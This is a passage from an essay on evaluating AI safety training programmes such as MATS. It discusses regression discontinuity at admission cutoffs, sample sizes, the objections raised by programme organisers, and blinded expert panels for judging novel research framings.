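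| 70–75 | Yes | 62% |
| 75–80 | Yes | 68% |

If each band contains the same number of people, 65% of the admitted applicants work in the field, compared with 43% of the rejected ones. The programme probably didn't cause all of this 22-percentage-point difference, because even among people it treated alike, the share working in the field rises by 6 points from one score band to the next.

The evaluator therefore fits a line to each side and compares the two lines at the cutoff score of 70. Starting from the middle of each band, the lower line reaches 49% at the cutoff and the upper line falls to 59%. The estimated effect of admission is the 10-percentage-point gap between them, less than half of the simple difference.

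This works only if nothing else changes at the cutoff of 70. If organisers raise the scores of people they like to get them in, applicants just above the cutoff will differ from those just below. An evaluator can look for a cluster of scores at or just above 70, and check whether applicants' age or number of earlier publications also jumps there.

The method makes sense only if scores cannot reliably rank similar applicants, which is probably the case. According to MATS, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Two applicants whose scores differ by a few points are therefore likely to be about equally promising.

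### Why thirty people are not enough

Suppose the programme admits thirty people, ten of whom scored close to the cutoff, and ten rejected applicants scored just as close. If about half of each group of ten end up in AI safety, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 44 percentage points. Even if all thirty participants were near the cutoff and the evaluator found thirty rejected applicants who were just as close, the margin would be 25 points, and an effect of 10 points would be too small to detect.

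The evaluator needs about 390 people on each side for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Fitting the two lines roughly quadruples this number, because a fitted line is least certain at its end. Small programmes would therefore have to pool their data and measure each applicant's score from the cutoff of the programme they applied to. The result would be an average over all the programmes, so a donor would learn little from it about a seminar on theory if most of the programmes train people to run experiments on language models.

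MATS is large enough to run a comparison on its own. In summer 2026 it made about 120 offers and waitlisted about 63 more people. A simple comparison of these two groups, without the fitted lines, would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Combining five such rounds would probably be enough to detect a 10-point effect.

MATS has no clear cutoff for final offers because each mentor ranks applicants separately. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides the 575 finalists in experimental research into tenths by application score. It reports a "strong floor" below which almost nobody succeeds, but its table shows that 19% of the lowest tenth got an offer, compared with 2% of the fourth tenth and 38% of the top tenth.

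MATS applied a sharper cutoff one stage earlier, when it advanced roughly the 600 highest-scoring applicants, but some people got around that too. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes a group of 14 applicants who had failed the scoring stage. Eight of them still ended up on a mentor's list, possibly because one mentor, Neel Nanda, runs his own selection.

Evaluators call an admissions cutoff fuzzy when crossing it changes an applicant's chance of admission but doesn't fully decide it. They correct for this by dividing the jump in outcomes at the cutoff by the jump in the chance of admission. If crossing the cutoff raises that chance by only 20 percentage points, a programme effect of 10 points appears as a jump of 2 points. Detecting that jump takes about 25 times as many people as it would if the cutoff fully decided admission.

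MATS may do better to treat each mentor's ranking as having its own cutoff, and compare the last person each mentor accepted with the first one left out. This gives only one or two pairs per mentor, but each round has about 100 mentors.

Applicants who narrowly miss a place also reapply. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of roughly 2,200 applicants in summer 2026 had applied before. If many people in the comparison group later join MATS or a similar fellowship, the study will mostly measure the effect of getting in a year earlier.

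### What MATS and others object to

Kidd says that MATS mainly tries to get people into AI safety sooner, and that many of them would have entered the field eventually. Thomas-Walters replied that this makes the study easier, because the time until someone's first job in the field is public and simple to compare.

Kidd objected mainly to a stronger design that another commenter had suggested, in which MATS would choose at random among its best applicants for one round. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and Kidd thinks the best mentors would leave if MATS assigned them someone else. He also argues that every cohort counts, because he expects human-level AI within a few years, and that MATS would have to wait 6 to 18 months to learn anything from the experiment.

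These are serious drawbacks given how little evidence one random draw would provide. With 120 people admitted and 120 turned away, the margin of error would still be about 13 percentage points. Studying past applicants avoids these problems, as Thomas-Walters pointed out, because no mentor would have to take anyone they hadn't chosen. Delay is not an obstacle either, because MATS has been running since late 2021 and the results for most of its cohorts can already be collected.

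Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never published them. He suspects that its staff do this better than an outside evaluator would, because few people have the expertise to judge AI safety work. That may be true, but nobody else can check the investigations. A grantmaker is also deciding whether MATS is a better use of money than the other applicants, which it can do without knowing how MATS's fellows would have done on their own. Open Philanthropy did publish much of its 2016 review of MIRI, so outsiders could see where the experts disagreed.

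Thomas-Walters had noticed that the organisations with the most money seemed to share the fewest details. According to Kidd, AI Safety Camp paid for an assessment because it was struggling to raise funds, while better-funded programmes had less reason to. Fear of a bad result is probably not the only reason programmes don't publish. After the audit appeared, ML4Good, which was not among the 17, released an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. It included a response rate and a full cost per outcome.

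Another commenter, who selects participants for ML4Good, objected that programmes admit fifteen people largely for the sake of the best three, who often achieve more than the other twelve combined. A regression discontinuity compares the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth, so it doesn't measure the programme's effect on those three. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make the most difference near the cutoff.

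Her answer is convincing about jobs but less so about new framings, because a brilliant newcomer who is sure to find a job may still spend their career on somebody else's question. A donor to open-ended theory wants to know whether a programme changes that.

Counting job placements also overstates a programme's effect if employers would otherwise have hired someone equally good, and a study of applicants can't correct for this. Suppose 30% of alumni in AI safety jobs would not have entered the field without the programme, and 30% of those jobs would otherwise have gone to someone clearly worse or stayed empty. If the two are unrelated, only 9% of placements benefit the field. Finding the second percentage means asking employers, and none of the 17 programmes has published that figure.

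### Measuring new framings

All these designs count jobs and papers, but a new way of framing a problem need not produce either. Evaluations can also undercount theoretical work if they define the field narrowly. *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*, a study of what employers want, limits technical AI safety to research that mainly studies current technology. It includes theory but favours theory with a strong basis in experiments. A reader objected that this neglects theoretical mathematics and careful philosophy. A programme that counted placements using this definition could record a successful theorist as having left the field.

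New framings are so rare that statistical comparisons are of little use in evaluating programmes meant to produce them. If 1% of similar applicants would start a new research agenda without a programme and 2% would with it, an evaluator would need about 2,300 participants and as many narrowly rejected applicants for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. MATS has supported just over 500 researchers in total. Refine scored zero out of five, but five participants are too few to show whether the programme worked.

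An evaluator could instead look for an earlier sign of the same thing. Everyone who reaches the last round of selection could write a page on what they think the central problem is and how one would recognise a solution. A year later, everyone, admitted or not, would write another. Experts would read all the pages in random order, without names or dates, and say whether each one states a problem in a way that is new to them and whether they would want someone to pursue it. Kidd mentioned a panel of experts as a possible quick measure, but that panel would judge the research that fellows produce by the end of the programme.

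The experts would have to score novelty and promise separately, which they may find hard. MATS found that mentors' ratings on four qualities mostly moved together, with a single factor explaining 60–70% of the variation. Its reviews of fellows' research plans also agreed only weakly with mentors' opinions.

Asking more experts reduces this noise. If two experts' marks have a correlation of 0.3, the average of five marks has a reliability of 0.68, where 1 would mean no noise. But an average can hide strong support from a single expert, which is what won logical induction its grant, so the panel should also report its highest marks.

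Blinding is difficult because readers may recognise an author from one paragraph. Experts who have spent ten years working within one framing may also mark down anything that ignores it. Participants who know that the panel rewards novelty will aim for novelty, much as AFFINE's participants aimed for whatever they thought the organisers wanted.

An evaluator could avoid relying on first impressions by waiting five years and then counting the agendas that began in a programme and that other people still pursue. Work by the founder's employees or by anyone in the same cohort would not count. The distinction between inner and outer alignment would pass this test, since many researchers with no connection to Oxford's scholars have used it. Most projects in this field would presumably fail, and a programme would have to list those too so that donors don't see only the successes.

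A research agenda's survival is an imperfect sign of its merit. Agent foundations attracted researchers for years while Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted its usefulness, and one rich funder can sustain a weak agenda. A researcher may also abandon a good framing because they need a salary. Five years is a long time to wait for donors who expect very capable AI before then.

The count would still not measure what the programme contributed, because some of the work might have happened without it. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus thought that something like his organisation's agenda, developmental interpretability, would probably have emerged without MATS, but more than a year later.

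Dated pages from every finalist, describing their ideas before the programme begins, would help to settle claims that a programme led to a particular idea. An evaluator could check whether a rejected applicant had already described the same idea, or whether the founder had written it down before the first day. The pages would take each applicant an hour or two to write, and programmes could start collecting them in their next round.
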